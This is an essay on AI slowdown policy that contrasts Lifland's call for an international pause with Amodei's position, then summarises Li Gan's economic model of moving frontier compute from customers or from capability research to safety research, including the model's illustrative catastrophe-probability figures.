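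Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a year or two of slowdown is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate, and to resume as slowly as possible if the talks fail. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, since a limit that binds every company would help protect those already in the lead.

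If Lifland is right, a domestic law that provides one more year still helps, but its main value may be that it makes a longer international slowdown possible. A funder who accepts his view has more reason to support diplomacy and verification, while one who accepts Amodei's has more reason to make sure that alignment teams can use the time.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, point out that delay can also do harm by postponing cures for diseases and other large benefits. They want the government to prepare now for a slowdown, through measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be small. Such preparation is more useful to someone who is unsure how hard alignment is, because she can wait to decide on the slowdown itself until she knows more.

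### A model of who gives up computing power

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled the trade-off between time and safety research in more detail in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a preprint dated November 2026. In the model, one company divides its computing power between capability research (making its AI stronger), safety research and serving customers. The company starts with 50% on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

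A regulator wants the company to do more safety research, and can take the extra computing power from either customer service or capability research. Using customers' share reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. Halving capability research, for example, would delay the finish by about four months.

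In Gan's model, the danger in any month is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger from each month at the present model level (a different *h* from the chance of a halt), *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress exposes the world to *h* for more months but also gives *S* more time to grow. Under Gan's main assumptions, the second effect is larger. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as assumed, slowing capability research would by itself increase the risk. Time and good safety research are therefore complements in this model, as Amodei's question about how to use the time would suggest.

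Gan compares taking computing power from customers with taking it from capability research by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose. The better source depends on how much of capability research's half of the computing power goes to customers once that research is finished. If they can use all of it, their share jumps from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot of service if the finish is delayed. Taking computing power from customers now then removes 0.084 units of danger per unit of lost service, against 0.062 for taking it from capability research. If customers stay at 45%, they lose less from a delay, and the figure for capability research rises to 0.111. The two sources are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5%. Below that share, taking the next bit of computing power from capability research removes more danger per unit of lost service.

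The threshold ranges from about 37% to 240% across four ways of valuing customer service, and above 95% capability research is always the cheaper source. The threshold also depends on how much of its computing power a company already spends on research. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That share includes free users, internal use and some safety work as well as capability research. If it were all capability research, capability research would be the cheaper source whatever customers could use later.

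In Gan's most striking result, the regulator lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. It does this by letting customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, and by spending most of the extra safety effort early. Safety's share of computing power starts above a third and returns to 5% about halfway through the rise in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger to come, and customers lose less when computing power is taken from them early because the models are still weaker. With a constant safety share and the same loss of service, the probability would fall only to 58%.

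This policy takes all its extra computing power from customers, so it doesn't delay any capabilities, and the fall in probability doesn't measure the value of a slowdown. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point. With a budget six times as large, slowing research would lower the probability from 30% to 21%, or to 14.5% if customers couldn't use the computing power it freed at the end.

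None of these figures estimates the real risk. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. The benefit of a pause is therefore an assumption of the model, and it implies that a year of ordinary safety work removes about 64% of all later danger. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the same kind of policy cuts it to 14%. The main version also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, and that safety knowledge gained from weaker models works equally well on stronger ones.

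Gan's regulator can enforce the new division of computing power from the first day, whereas real campaigners would have to win that authority through politics. If a campaign raised the chance of such a rule by one percentage point, it would lower the risk by 0.24 percentage points in the 75% scenario. If safety research were so unproductive that the rule cut the risk by only 4 points, the same campaign would lower it by 0.04 points.
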